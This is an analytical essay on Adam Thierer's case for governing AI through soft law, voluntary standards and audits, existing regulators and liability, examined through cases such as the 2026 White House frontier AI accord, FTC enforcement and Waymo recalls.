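# Adam Thierer on governing AI through soft law, existing regulators and liability

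## What soft law is and why Thierer thinks AI needs it

Adam Thierer is an American technology policy analyst and a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. His books include *Permissionless Innovation* and *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance*, and he has long defended the freedom to try new technologies without first asking officials for permission. He thinks voluntary standards, negotiated best practices, existing agencies and the courts should do most of the governing of artificial intelligence, and that lawmakers should be slow to add licensing or pre-approval requirements.

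### Hard and soft law, before and after harm

*Hard law* means the statutes and formal regulations that a government can enforce directly. The US Civil Rights Act, for example, forbids an employer to discriminate, whether a manager or a program ranks the job applicants. In *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors*, Thierer (2020) defines hard law as binding and formally issued by officials who follow accepted procedures. Repealing a regulation also fits this definition, so deregulation counts as hard law.

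*Soft law* covers guidance, codes, standards and commitments that create expectations but that government cannot directly enforce. For the hiring program, it might be an agency's advice on testing for bias, or a code of conduct that vendors negotiate with civil rights groups and sign. A vendor does not break the law merely by ignoring the advice.

Hard law can be *ex ante* or *ex post*. Ex ante regulation sets conditions that a product must satisfy before anyone builds or sells it, such as a licence for the hiring program. Ex post remedies come after a harm or a deception, as when a rejected applicant sues or a regulator fines the vendor for false claims about accuracy. Thierer mostly objects to ex ante regulation, and he relies on ex post remedies as a backstop.

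The question of timing involves a choice between two defaults. Thierer prefers *permissionless innovation*, under which the vendor may sell its program unless someone shows serious harm. Under the *precautionary principle*, the vendor must hold the program back until it has shown that it is safe. The choice determines who bears the burden of proof, which matters most when there is little evidence, as is usually the case for a new product.

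### "Soft Law for Hard Problems"

Thierer set out his account of soft law at length in *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2018), written with Ryan Hagemann and Jennifer Huddleston (then publishing as Jennifer Huddleston Skees). They describe the "twilight" of traditional regulation and its gradual replacement by informal mechanisms. They list these mechanisms in driverless cars, commercial drones, internet-connected devices and medical technology, mostly at the US federal level, and conclude that soft law will become the norm for a great many industries, "for better or worse".

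The three authors laid out their reasoning in slides they prepared in February 2018. They argue that technology changes faster than law and that government is becoming less able to adapt. Meanwhile, entrepreneurs evade rules they find pointless, as Uber and Airbnb did, companies move to friendlier jurisdictions, and lightly regulated newcomers compete with heavily regulated incumbents. The authors call the combined result "spontaneous private deregulation", in which laws become less effective without being repealed. They describe driverless cars and medical devices as "born captive", because an agency already oversaw their field, and AI in general as "born free".

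The instruments they list include guidance documents, agency workshops and reports, codes of conduct, industry self-regulation and "sandboxes", which are supervised trials under relaxed rules. The most important is the multistakeholder process, in which companies, civil society, experts and officials, often convened by an agency, negotiate best practices. Hagemann, in American Action Forum's *What Policymakers Need to Know About Soft Law*, calls the products of this system "soft criteria". Some of these practices date back to at least 1906, when the federal Bureau of Chemistry, the forerunner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had to remind the public that its published opinions were advisory and added nothing to the food and drug rules.

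The authors advocate soft law but call their own conclusions "somewhat reluctant" and acknowledge several drawbacks. They list weak congressional oversight, poor transparency about who takes part, doubt about how anyone could challenge an informal action, and uncertainty over whether it will last or be binding. They also list "certainty regarding possible agency actions" as an advantage, which is in tension with the last drawback. To keep soft law from turning into "soft despotism", they propose annual transparency reports, White House review of guidance documents, budget penalties for agencies that abuse their power, and less judicial deference to agencies. The Supreme Court reduced that deference in 2024 when it overruled the *Chevron* doctrine.

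The inventory shows that soft law has spread, but not that hard law has shrunk as a result. The FDA fits the thesis poorly. By the authors' own count, it issues more than 100 guidance documents a year, more than any other agency, yet it still decides which new drugs may go on sale. Its soft law adds to a strict ex ante regime. By 2020 Thierer was describing soft and hard law as symbiotic and warning against treating them as an either-or choice, which fits the evidence better than "twilight" does.

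### The argument for AI

Thierer (2023), in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, applies this thinking to AI. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Technology changes faster than governments can write rules for it.
2. Congress is gridlocked, and the agencies it delegates to are overloaded.
3. AI is a general-purpose technology, hard to define and mobile across borders.
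4. Informal tools adapt faster, and their errors are cheaper to correct.
5. So informal tools should be the default for AI, with stricter rules held in reserve.

### The pacing problem

The *pacing problem* is the gap that opens when technology changes faster than the law can. It arises partly from supply, because a product can reach the market while regulators are still working on its predecessor. Demand also contributes to it. In an essay for the blog Technology Liberation Front (2018), Thierer argues that people quickly make new tools part of daily life and then expect better ones, which makes it very hard for regulators to take anything away.

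Few people in the field dispute that the gap exists, but opinions differ on whether it is bad and what to do about it. Huddleston (2019), in *Soft Law and Emerging Technology in the States*, points out that slow policy sometimes helps innovators by letting a technology emerge before anyone restricts it, and sometimes hinders them when old rules block adoption. The gap is widest for rules that name a particular technology or prescribe a method. By contrast, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers the hiring program without amendment because it forbids an outcome. Thierer relies on this durability when he argues that existing statutes can handle much of what goes wrong with AI. The pacing problem is therefore a good argument against detailed technical mandates but a weak one against hard law in general.

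The slowness of regulation could also be a reason to speed agencies up. The American Academy of Actuaries, a professional body, makes the same complaints about bureaucratic inertia and asks regulators to build the knowledge they need for faster rulemaking. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, whom Thierer quotes on how far public regulation lags behind AI, proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. Their scheme is still hard law, but it is meant to move faster. Thierer's premise that regulation is slow doesn't rule out any of these options, so he needs his next premise to do so.

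### A gridlocked Congress and its agencies

Thierer (2022) develops this premise most fully in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute. Congress has little time and few technical staff, and it gives technology bills low priority. By the time members understand one problem, a more pressing one has replaced it. They also have a reason not to act, since they can pass hard questions to an agency and blame it when things go badly. The agencies then get more work than they can handle, and their structure predates the technologies they oversee.

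Rules that do get through tend to stay as written. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that agencies had never updated 68 percent of federal regulations and had updated another 17 percent only once. His 2020 article gives the first figure as 67 percent. Old rules can still be good ones, so these figures are better evidence of neglect than of harm. One possible remedy, included in the 2018 slides, is to require every technology regulation to expire within two years. But if Congress is as gridlocked as Thierer describes, this requirement could easily amount to repeal.

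Thierer partly accepts the case for more money and staff. He thinks extra expertise in Congress would help members decide which technologies need urgent attention, and he welcomes the technology assessment team that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit arm, set up in 2019. But he doubts that more resources would end the habit of shifting responsibility to others. He also argues that governance tends to get worse as its scale grows, particularly on complex matters. He supports this broader claim with examples, such as the decade it can now take to get a highway permit, but does not systematically compare well-funded regulators with poorly funded ones.

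Legislatures elsewhere have since passed AI laws. The EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, entered into force in August 2024. It bans some uses of AI, sets duties for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants, and places obligations on the makers of general-purpose models. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's governor signed a comparable law that December. These laws disprove any claim that hard law on AI is impractical everywhere, but Thierer's 2022 forecast was only that little would come from Congress.

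The European case also gives some support to Thierer's premise that technology outpaces law. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, and negotiators then added obligations for general-purpose models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards behind them were not ready. But the EU did pass the law, which counts against his premise about legislative gridlock.

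### A technology without edges or borders

Thierer argues that AI differs from earlier subjects of regulation because nearly every organisation will use it and nobody can say exactly what counts as AI. His example is the driverless car, which is both a new kind of computer and an ordinary automobile covered by decades of existing rules. A single AI statute would have to cover both that car and a hiring program.

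The difficulty of defining AI is a stronger argument against a single AI statute than against hard law in general, because a legislature can regulate hiring decisions or cars without defining "AI". Thierer himself assumes this when he relies on sector regulators.

Thierer's case for soft law also rests on the premise that inventors can move to wherever the law treats them best, which he calls "innovation arbitrage". The 2018 slides list drone companies testing in Australia and Canada and the genetic-testing company 23andMe operating in Britain. Soft law has an advantage here because a voluntary standard can apply across borders without a treaty. But a company that moves its laboratory still wants to keep its customers. The EU applies its AI Act to any provider that places a system on the European market, wherever the provider is based, so a threat to leave is weaker against a large market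 than against a small one.

### Muddling through

Thierer argues that officials learn better with informal tools, drawing on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, whose 1959 article "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" described policymaking as a series of small, imperfect steps. Policy, Lindblom wrote, "is not made once and for all; it is re-made endlessly." By taking small steps, Thierer argues, officials can test a prediction before going further, do less damage if they are wrong, and undo mistakes sooner. Soft law, in his view, works this way. For instance, the Department of Transportation issued its driverless-car guidance in numbered versions, as software companies do, with new editions in 2017 and 2018.

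Lindblom's argument supports small steps, but he was writing about public administrators, and he doesn't require the steps to be voluntary. An agency that amended a binding rule for hiring programs every year would also be muddling through. Thierer has to show that agencies cannot do this in practice, so his case depends again on congressional gridlock and the Deloitte figures.

Because soft law is easy to revise, officials can also drop it quickly. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, recounts how the Trump administration rescinded earlier executive orders on AI oversight and turned the federal AI Safety Institute into a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2026 it then issued an order creating the first federal review framework for frontier models, the most capable systems. Executive orders bind federal agencies, so they are not strictly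 soft law, but they share this weakness. Federal policy changed direction and then partly reversed without a new statute. Courts offer some protection. Blake Emerson, writing in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues that when people have built plans and investments around non-binding guidance, an agency must consider that reliance before withdrawing it. Companies have no such duty when they abandon their own pledges.

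Thierer saw part of this problem in 2022, when he asked whether regulators of driverless cars, with no formal rules to bind them, might "suddenly pull the rug out" from under innovators. He was worried about the companies, but a job applicant rejected by a hiring program has a similar worry about the vendor, which might quietly stop running the bias tests it promised.

The evidence on whether soft law achieves its aims is discouraging. A survey described in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* scored soft-law programmes on more than 100 criteria and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that their commitments were met. Outside AI, the law professor Cary Coglianese examined three voluntary environmental schemes, covering company management systems, sustainable forests and energy-efficient buildings. In *Environmental Soft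 Law As a Governance Strategy* he concludes that such schemes are appealing in theory but can be "quite limited" in what they achieve.

Thierer replies in the 2020 article that soft law should be compared with the real alternative, "which in many cases may be no governance scheme whatsoever". That standard is reasonable for a country whose legislature does nothing, but it is harder for soft law to meet where the legislature has acted. After reviewing four areas of internet policy in the same article, Thierer concedes that soft law is more likely to produce lasting results on technical questions, such as managing domain names, than on contested values like privacy and online safety. This matters for AI because questions such as whether a hiring program is fair involve contested values.

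### Second-best or default

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University and a leading scholar of soft law, shares most of these premises. He calls governing emerging technology a "wicked problem" with no single best solution, and recommends a mix of "second-best strategies" that overlap and sometimes compete. Marchant and his colleagues expect soft law to dominate AI governance for some time, "whether by choice or necessity", but say it cannot solve every problem alone.

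Thierer quotes Marchant with approval, and in the 2022 report he also calls soft law "our second-best option". The Carnegie Council article allows that one might ideally prefer hard law, but accepts soft law because waiting for legislation would be irresponsible. Thierer observed in 2020 that soft law could also be a second-best choice for supporters of deregulation, who have as little hope of getting their way in Congress as supporters of new rules do. People with opposite first choices can thus agree on soft law for as long as Congress is deadlocked. If Congress could legislate again, those who had settled for soft law out of necessity would have reason to ask for statutes. Thierer would still prefer permissionless innovation, and by 2023 he was describing soft law's informality as its "primary strength". His case for using soft law to govern AI therefore rests partly on necessity, which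 new legislation can weaken, and partly on merit, which depends on how well soft law has worked.

Neither argument leads Thierer to rule out stricter law. In the 2023 study, he accepts that some further ex ante constraints on AI "may eventually become more necessary", but asks policymakers to try existing remedies first. He places the default near the permissionless end of a spectrum and lets policy move towards restriction from there. In 2022 he wrote that critics who call for formal rules are correct "in many instances". He also said that precaution is easiest to justify when the alleged harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, or directly threatens life and limb. He added that so-called existential risks need more immediate regulatory attention than other concerns.

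These criteria are looser than they look. A driverless car can kill or injure people, yet Thierer opposes requiring approval before driverless cars go on the market. He argues that human drivers already kill so many people that delay would lead to more deaths. In practice, he weighs the harm a product might do against the harm of going without it. Crash statistics can inform that comparison for driverless cars, but regulators would have very little data for an AI system whose worst failure has never happened. Thierer does not say how much evidence should be enough to move them from the default.

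## From ethical principles to standards, certification and audits

In his 2023 study, Thierer calls the first phase of AI soft law "aspirational" and says its success will depend on how well developers turn broad goals into concrete practices. He proposes moving from shared values to technical standards, and then to trained ethics officers, seals of approval and voluntary audits, with federal agencies convening the parties as problems arise. For example, a hiring software vendor that promised to be fair would have a documented test for bias, a qualified employee to run it and an outsider to check the results.

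### What the counts of principles show

Thierer relies on three surveys, all older than ChatGPT, for his claim that developers already share the values. In 2019 researchers in Switzerland compared 84 ethical frameworks for AI and found them converging on transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy. In 2021 scholars at Arizona State University published a count of 634 soft-law programmes for AI, which Thierer dates to 2016–2019, and found similar agreement. A 2022 survey of 225 AI startups found that 58 percent had AI principles.

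These counts show that the subject had attracted much attention and that people had begun to use the same vocabulary, but not how anyone behaved. The Swiss team also found that the frameworks differed over which principles mattered most and what each one meant. One vendor might make its hiring program select men and women at equal rates, while another makes its own equally accurate for both. Both could say they had endorsed fairness, although the two aims can conflict. Thierer quotes the team's remark that non-binding frameworks have had an influence "comparable to that of legislative norms" in certain fields, but the remark leaves open whether AI is one of them.

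Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant, who created the Arizona State database, report in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* that about 30 percent of its 634 programmes (roughly 190) publicly mention a mechanism for enforcement or implementation. The true share may be lower, since a document can mention a committee that never meets, or higher, since some organisations may have procedures they don't publish. Gutierrez and Marchant call the lack of enforcement the main weakness of soft law and say that it works only when the participants' incentives align. They also date the programmes to 2001–2019, with about 90 percent from the last three years of that period, so Thierer's range is slightly off. Governments created 36 percent of the programmes, so AI soft law has not been solely industry self-regulation.

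### Standards and the people who apply them

A standard improves on a principle because an outsider can check whether a company has followed it. Thierer puts most of his hope in organizations that predate modern AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), formed in 1946, has 163 national standards bodies as members. It published safety requirements for personal care robots in 2014 and guidance on managing AI risk in 2023. UL, formerly Underwriters Laboratories, has a standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which has more than 420,000 members, produced *Ethically Aligned Design*, whose second version was 263 pages long. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has had a code of ethics since the early 1970s and revised it in 2018.

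Most large technology companies employ members of these organisations, so the standards have some influence even though they have no legal force. But following a risk-management standard shows only that a company took the right steps. The hiring vendor can learn from ISO's guidance how to look for bias and record what it finds, but someone still has to decide how much bias is too much.

Thierer wants companies to put people in charge of such decisions, through ethics committees, chief ethical officers and outside advisers. His own examples show how much these arrangements depend on publicity. In 2022 Axon, the maker of the Taser, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones against the advice of its AI ethics board. It halted the project only after nine board members publicly resigned in protest. A vendor of hiring software is less likely to attract that kind of publicity.

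Thierer's model for training these officers is the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), founded in 2000, which certifies privacy managers and technologists. He points out that its credentials became widely accepted even though the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. But as he notes elsewhere in the study, the country does have privacy laws for health, finance and children's data, and companies need people who understand them. The IAPP therefore shows that a profession can grow without one comprehensive statute, but it doesn't show that a profession can grow without hard law. Thierer also concedes that AI ethics is a broader field than privacy and will be harder to certify.

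Certified officers could then help their companies earn a seal of approval. Britain's standards body has awarded its Kitemark to products since 1903, and UL offers similar marks in the United States. Thierer thinks AI may suffer from too many competing efforts. He contrasts it with entertainment, where films and video games each have a single, consistent rating system, so parents know what to expect. He doubts a formal rating system would work for AI ethics but thinks a general certificate of compliance might.

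The comparison with film ratings is a good argument for consolidation but weaker evidence that a seal would be reliable. Raters can watch the whole film, it stays the same after release, and they only have to describe it. An AI system may change every week and behave differently for each customer, and its certifiers would also have to vouch for its maker's conduct. Any certificate for the hiring program would need an expiry date and a rule about which updates cancel it.

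### Voluntary audits and a standing committee

An algorithmic audit is a review of an AI system against stated goals such as safety, privacy or fairness. Thierer supports voluntary audits and would base them on the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, released in January 2023. The framework is also voluntary, and describes how an organisation can identify and manage risks without prescribing one method for everyone. Audits are in companies' own interest, since they may catch a fault before it leads to a lawsuit or a scandal. A market of internal auditors, specialist law firms and algorithmic consultants was already forming when Thierer wrote.

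For the government's part, Thierer proposes that NIST and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, form a standing committee to bring developers, academics and activists together as needed. He sees this as easier than creating an AI regulator. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had seen a need for something like it. They complained that the field lacked shared norms for publishing the results of "red teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and suggested a neutral forum.

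In *Comments of the R Street Institute*, Thierer told the NTIA in 2023 to "encourage, but do not force" audits. He added that no agency could require them without clear authority from Congress.

### The case against mandatory audits

Congress had already considered two such requirements. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 would have made companies assess the impact of automated decisions and file the assessments with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A privacy bill from the same year would have required annual assessments from large data holders. Thierer fears that mandates like these would become slow and expensive, and that officials could use them to put political pressure on companies.

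Thierer's main evidence comes from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the 1969 law that makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major actions. Some advocates of algorithmic assessments had proposed it as a model. By his figures, the first impact statements were sometimes under 10 pages long, while the average now exceeds 600 pages and takes 4.5 years, and some took 17 years or more. He concludes that a similar process would "likely grind AI innovation to a halt", because opponents could use each stage to block a product and the audit would be out of date before anyone finished it.

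All these figures come from a single 2020 essay by the economist Eli Dourado and describe only the most demanding kind of review. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that full impact statements made up less than 1 percent of NEPA reviews, by the government's estimate, while about 95 percent of cases went through a short exemption process. The average impact statement is therefore a poor guide to the review an average AI product would face, though it may be a fair guide for a controversial one.

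The comparison with NEPA also depends on whether an audit can block a product's release. Under NEPA, an agency must finish its review before it acts, and opponents can sue if they think the review is inadequate, so delay is part of the process. An assessment that a company files once a year, while its product stays on the market, does not create the same power to block. Thierer partly allows for this by making his prediction conditional on a "rigid regulatory regime". His argument works well against audits as a condition of release, but much less well against a duty to test and report.

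The growth of environmental impact statements from 10 pages to 600 is harder to dismiss. Congress didn't vote for 600-page documents in 1969. Agencies added material over decades, partly to protect themselves in court, and AI audits could grow in the same way. In June 2023, two months after Thierer's study appeared, Congress limited most impact statements to 150 pages and two years of preparation. A legislature can therefore correct a procedure that has grown too long, but this correction took more than half a century.

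Thierer also objects to the cost of compliance. In the NTIA filing, he cites a European Commission estimate that complying with the AI Act would cost roughly $193,000 to $330,000 at the start and $71,400 a year after that. Such sums could put a small vendor out of business but would hardly affect the largest developers. This is a good reason to exempt small companies, and California's SB 53 already limits its main duties to the largest developers.

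### Do audits of values have right answers?

Thierer's other objection is that no audit can calculate the correct amount of privacy or fairness. "Auditing an algorithm is nothing like auditing an accounting ledger," he told the NTIA, because the numbers in a ledger either add up or they don't. He also quotes supporters of audits who admit that their field must settle basic problems before its findings are reliable.

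Thierer is right that people cannot choose a value by arithmetic, but once they have chosen one, an auditor can often measure performance against it. US employment guidelines have included such a measure since 1978. If a selection method picks one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most selected group, agencies generally treat that as evidence of adverse impact. The threshold is a debatable convention, but two auditors with the same data should get the same ratio. Testing selection rates also fits Thierer's own request in the filing that policy focus on how systems perform in specific contexts, not on how they work inside.

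Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and to publish a summary. The law sets no passing score, so the city did not have to define fairness. But compliance looks poor. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers, and they found published audits from only 18. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it. New York's experience weakens the claim that nobody can audit for values, but it also shows that a mandate with vague scope and little enforcement may achieve no more than a voluntary code.

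The difficulties Thierer raises, such as disputed definitions and fast-changing software, also apply to voluntary audits. Voluntary audits cost less and are easier to redesign than mandatory ones, but outsiders have less reason to trust a favourable result because the company being examined usually picks the auditor and the criteria.

### Whether companies keep their promises

The NTIA's talks on facial recognition were a hard test of the convening model. Thierer lists the technology among those for which agencies have used soft law. The talks opened in early 2014 with companies, trade associations and privacy advocates. In June 2015 nine consumer and privacy groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Consumer Federation of America, walked out. They said companies would not agree even that a business should need consent before using the technology to identify a stranger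 by name on a public street. The others continued, and the NTIA published best practices in 2016 without that rule.

The process produced a document, but the two sides could not agree on a basic rule about consent, the question that mattered most to one of them. A convener cannot impose a result, so companies that were content with the existing law had little reason to compromise. Thierer argues in the 2023 study that soft law handles conflicts between values more flexibly than hard law, but that flexibility was little help in this dispute. His proposed committee would face the same problem whenever one party preferred no agreement.

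Commitments that companies have already made are easier to assess. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed up to eight voluntary AI commitments they had negotiated with the Biden White House. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The companies averaged a little over half of the available points, and OpenAI came first with 83 percent. They did worst on securing model weights, the numerical values a thief would need to run a stolen model. The average score there was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

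A low score here means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, though it may have done so. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security, so their scores on protecting model weights probably understate what they do. Even so, the public can't rely on a commitment that nobody outside the company can check. If reputation worked as strongly as Thierer hopes, companies that made the same public promises should not differ so much in the evidence they can show of keeping them.

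### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reported that the signing came amid growing calls for tighter limits on powerful AI. The accord has four layers, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

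1. Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and for attempts to gain unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

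The second layer responds to a real weakness in how companies handle internal warnings. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored cybersecurity concerns its staff raised months before the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI now faces a class action over the hack. A team with real authority might have forced the company to take those concerns seriously.

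Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Duball notes that when Trump named the agencies that would deal with misuse of the models, he left out the FTC, which can act against companies that break public promises. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as "a start".

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord's wording supports his objection. The auditor must assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. A developer with weak controls could therefore pass if they worked as designed. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026)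 similarly concludes that the accord needs to be backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight.

Minimum standards could partly answer Wheeler. Reuters reported in December 2026, in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", that the six companies had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Much will depend on how demanding the standards are and whether the auditors publish anything. In early December both deadlines are still ahead, so nobody can yet score the companies on the accord as Wang and colleagues scored them on the earlier commitments.

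The libertarian Cato Institute gave the accord a qualified welcome in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026), which calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation but says that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. The accord has the voluntary audits and internal overseers that Adam Thierer recommended in 2023. But he also wanted professional bodies, academics and activists to help write the best practices, with NIST's public framework as the starting point for audits. The accord's only signatories are the president and six chief executives. Five of the executives run companies that build the models the auditors will examine, and the sixth runs Nvidia, which sells the chips used to run those models.

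## Existing regulators, recalls and lawsuits as the backstop

The September 2026 accord and most of the codes and standards Thierer recommends carry no penalty for companies that ignore them. He relies on existing laws for enforcement. In the 2023 study, he points out that the United States has no Federal Computer Commission, yet legal remedies are available when a computer does harm. He expects the same to be true of AI.

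Law applied after the fact can support soft law in two ways. If a company breaks a safety commitment it has published, a regulator can treat the commitment as a deceptive claim. Courts also often accept industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, so a company that ignores a widely adopted code may find a negligence suit harder to defend. But the threat of a deception case also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because a vendor that promises only to take fairness seriously faces much less risk than one that promises to test its hiring program for bias every month.

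### Six kinds of remedy

Thierer's list has six entries, which differ in who has to act and how much they have to prove.

| Remedy | Who acts | What they must show | What the developer can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | The FTC and state attorneys general | A claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers on something important, or a practice whose substantial harm consumers cannot avoid and its benefits do not outweigh | Control over the practice, under an order that can last 20 years; fines, mainly for breaking an order or under state law |
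| Product recalls | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for vehicles, the FDA for medical devices, the Consumer Product Safety Commission for household goods | A defect that creates a serious safety risk | The cost of repairs or refunds, and sales in the meantime |
| Common-law liability | The injured person | Carelessness, a defective design or a missing warning, and that it caused the injury | Damages, sometimes including punitive damages |
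| Contract and property law | A customer or a landowner | A broken term, or an intrusion such as a drone's trespass | Damages, refunds or a court order to stop |
| Insurance | The insurer | Nothing in court; the insurer makes its own estimate of the risk | Higher premiums, or cover altogether |
| Civil rights and sector statutes | Agencies, and people such as rejected job applicants or borrowers | Unlawful discrimination, or misuse of protected health, financial or children's data | Damages, back pay, penalties or a court order to change the system |

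The coverage is uneven. The three recall agencies deal mainly with physical products, and none has clear power to recall a hiring program or a chatbot. Insurance gives a developer a reason to be careful only if the developer expects lawsuits. Civil rights law has traditionally applied to the employer that rejects an applicant, so the software vendor's liability is uncertain.

Derek Mobley, a job applicant, is testing that last point in a federal court in California. He sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools had helped employers reject him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In 2024 the judge let his main claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling supports Thierer's view that courts can extend old statutes to new technology.

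However, agencies can stop enforcing a statute that has not been repealed. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to "disparate impact" cases, in which a neutral-looking test is unlawful because of its unequal results. Applicants can still bring such cases, but they must find the evidence and money without an agency's help.

Thierer himself called the agencies "overwhelmed" in 2022, which also weakens his case for relying on them. He could reply that pursuing a few proven harms takes less work than reviewing every product in advance. That is probably true, but enforcing the law after harm occurs is difficult too. A report from Georgetown Law (2026) lists obstacles including regulators' inability to monitor algorithmic systems and the difficulty of assigning responsibility inside large organisations. It proposes that several agencies with overlapping powers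 compete to enforce the law, so that one agency's failure does not leave a gap.

### A safety promise that reached the FTC

Evolv Technologies sold AI-powered scanners to schools and advertised that they could pick out weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. In October 2022, a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. The FTC filed a complaint in November 2024, alleging that Evolv had made false claims about what its scanners could detect. In a settlement, Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let certain schools cancel their contracts, but paid no fine.

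The FTC did not need an AI statute to act. It only had to compare the advertising with the product, not decide how accurate a weapons scanner should be. But the settlement came two years after the stabbing and cost the company little, partly because a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, had taken away the agency's main route to recovering consumers' money in court.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that FTC penalties are "little more than a budget line" for the biggest firms. The FTC can punish a large company severely, but usually only for a second offence. Facebook settled with the FTC in 2012 over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion, about 9 percent of the previous year's revenue, for violating that settlement.

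### The driverless-car case

Driverless cars are Thierer's main example of soft law and ex post law working together. In September 2016 NHTSA said it was considering pre-market approval, under which nobody could build or sell a highly automated vehicle until the agency had assessed its safety. Aircraft certification was a possible model. The agency acknowledged that this would require new legislation and many more staff, and that aircraft certification typically takes three to five years. Certifying the Boeing 787 took eight years and 200,000 hours of federal staff time.

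That number of hours amounts to about a dozen full-time employees over eight years, which a government could easily afford. Thierer's argument about delay is stronger. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and an eight-year review starting then would end in 2028. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so keeping a much safer car off the road for that long would mean more deaths. Certification also misses some defects. Regulators grounded the 787 in January 2013, about 15 months after its first passenger flight, because its batteries had overheated.

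The Department of Transportation dropped the idea and turned to voluntary guidance, in which, as Thierer notes, "should consider" replaced "shall" and "must". NHTSA kept its recall power. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 362,000 cars over their Full Self-Driving software and fixed them with an over-the-air update. Thierer writes that the agency mandated the recall. Tesla called it voluntary, though it acted at NHTSA's request and disagreed with the agency's analysis. The recall shows how quickly a whole fleet can be fixed when the remedy is software. It is a weaker example of governing driverless cars, because Full Self-Driving required a human driver to supervise it.

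The best evidence for Thierer's side came later. Waymo publishes comparisons of its crash record with that of human drivers, and reports far fewer crashes that cause injuries. The company has an interest in the result, but outsiders can check much of it because NHTSA issued a binding order in 2021 that requires operators to report their crashes. Some of the best evidence that soft law has succeeded therefore depends on a legal requirement.

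The recall record is less encouraging. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The problem recurred, and on November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the decision. Three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and it suspended freeway driving in its other markets.

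New federal recalls came only after that. Waymo announced two on November 20, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). They covered all 4,488 of its cars, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). One was for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. None of this contradicts the injury figures, since a car that enters a closed lane and hits nobody doesn't add to the crash count. But the June recall had not removed the hazard, and it was a state agency that took the cars off the freeway.

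### State permits and the soft-law label

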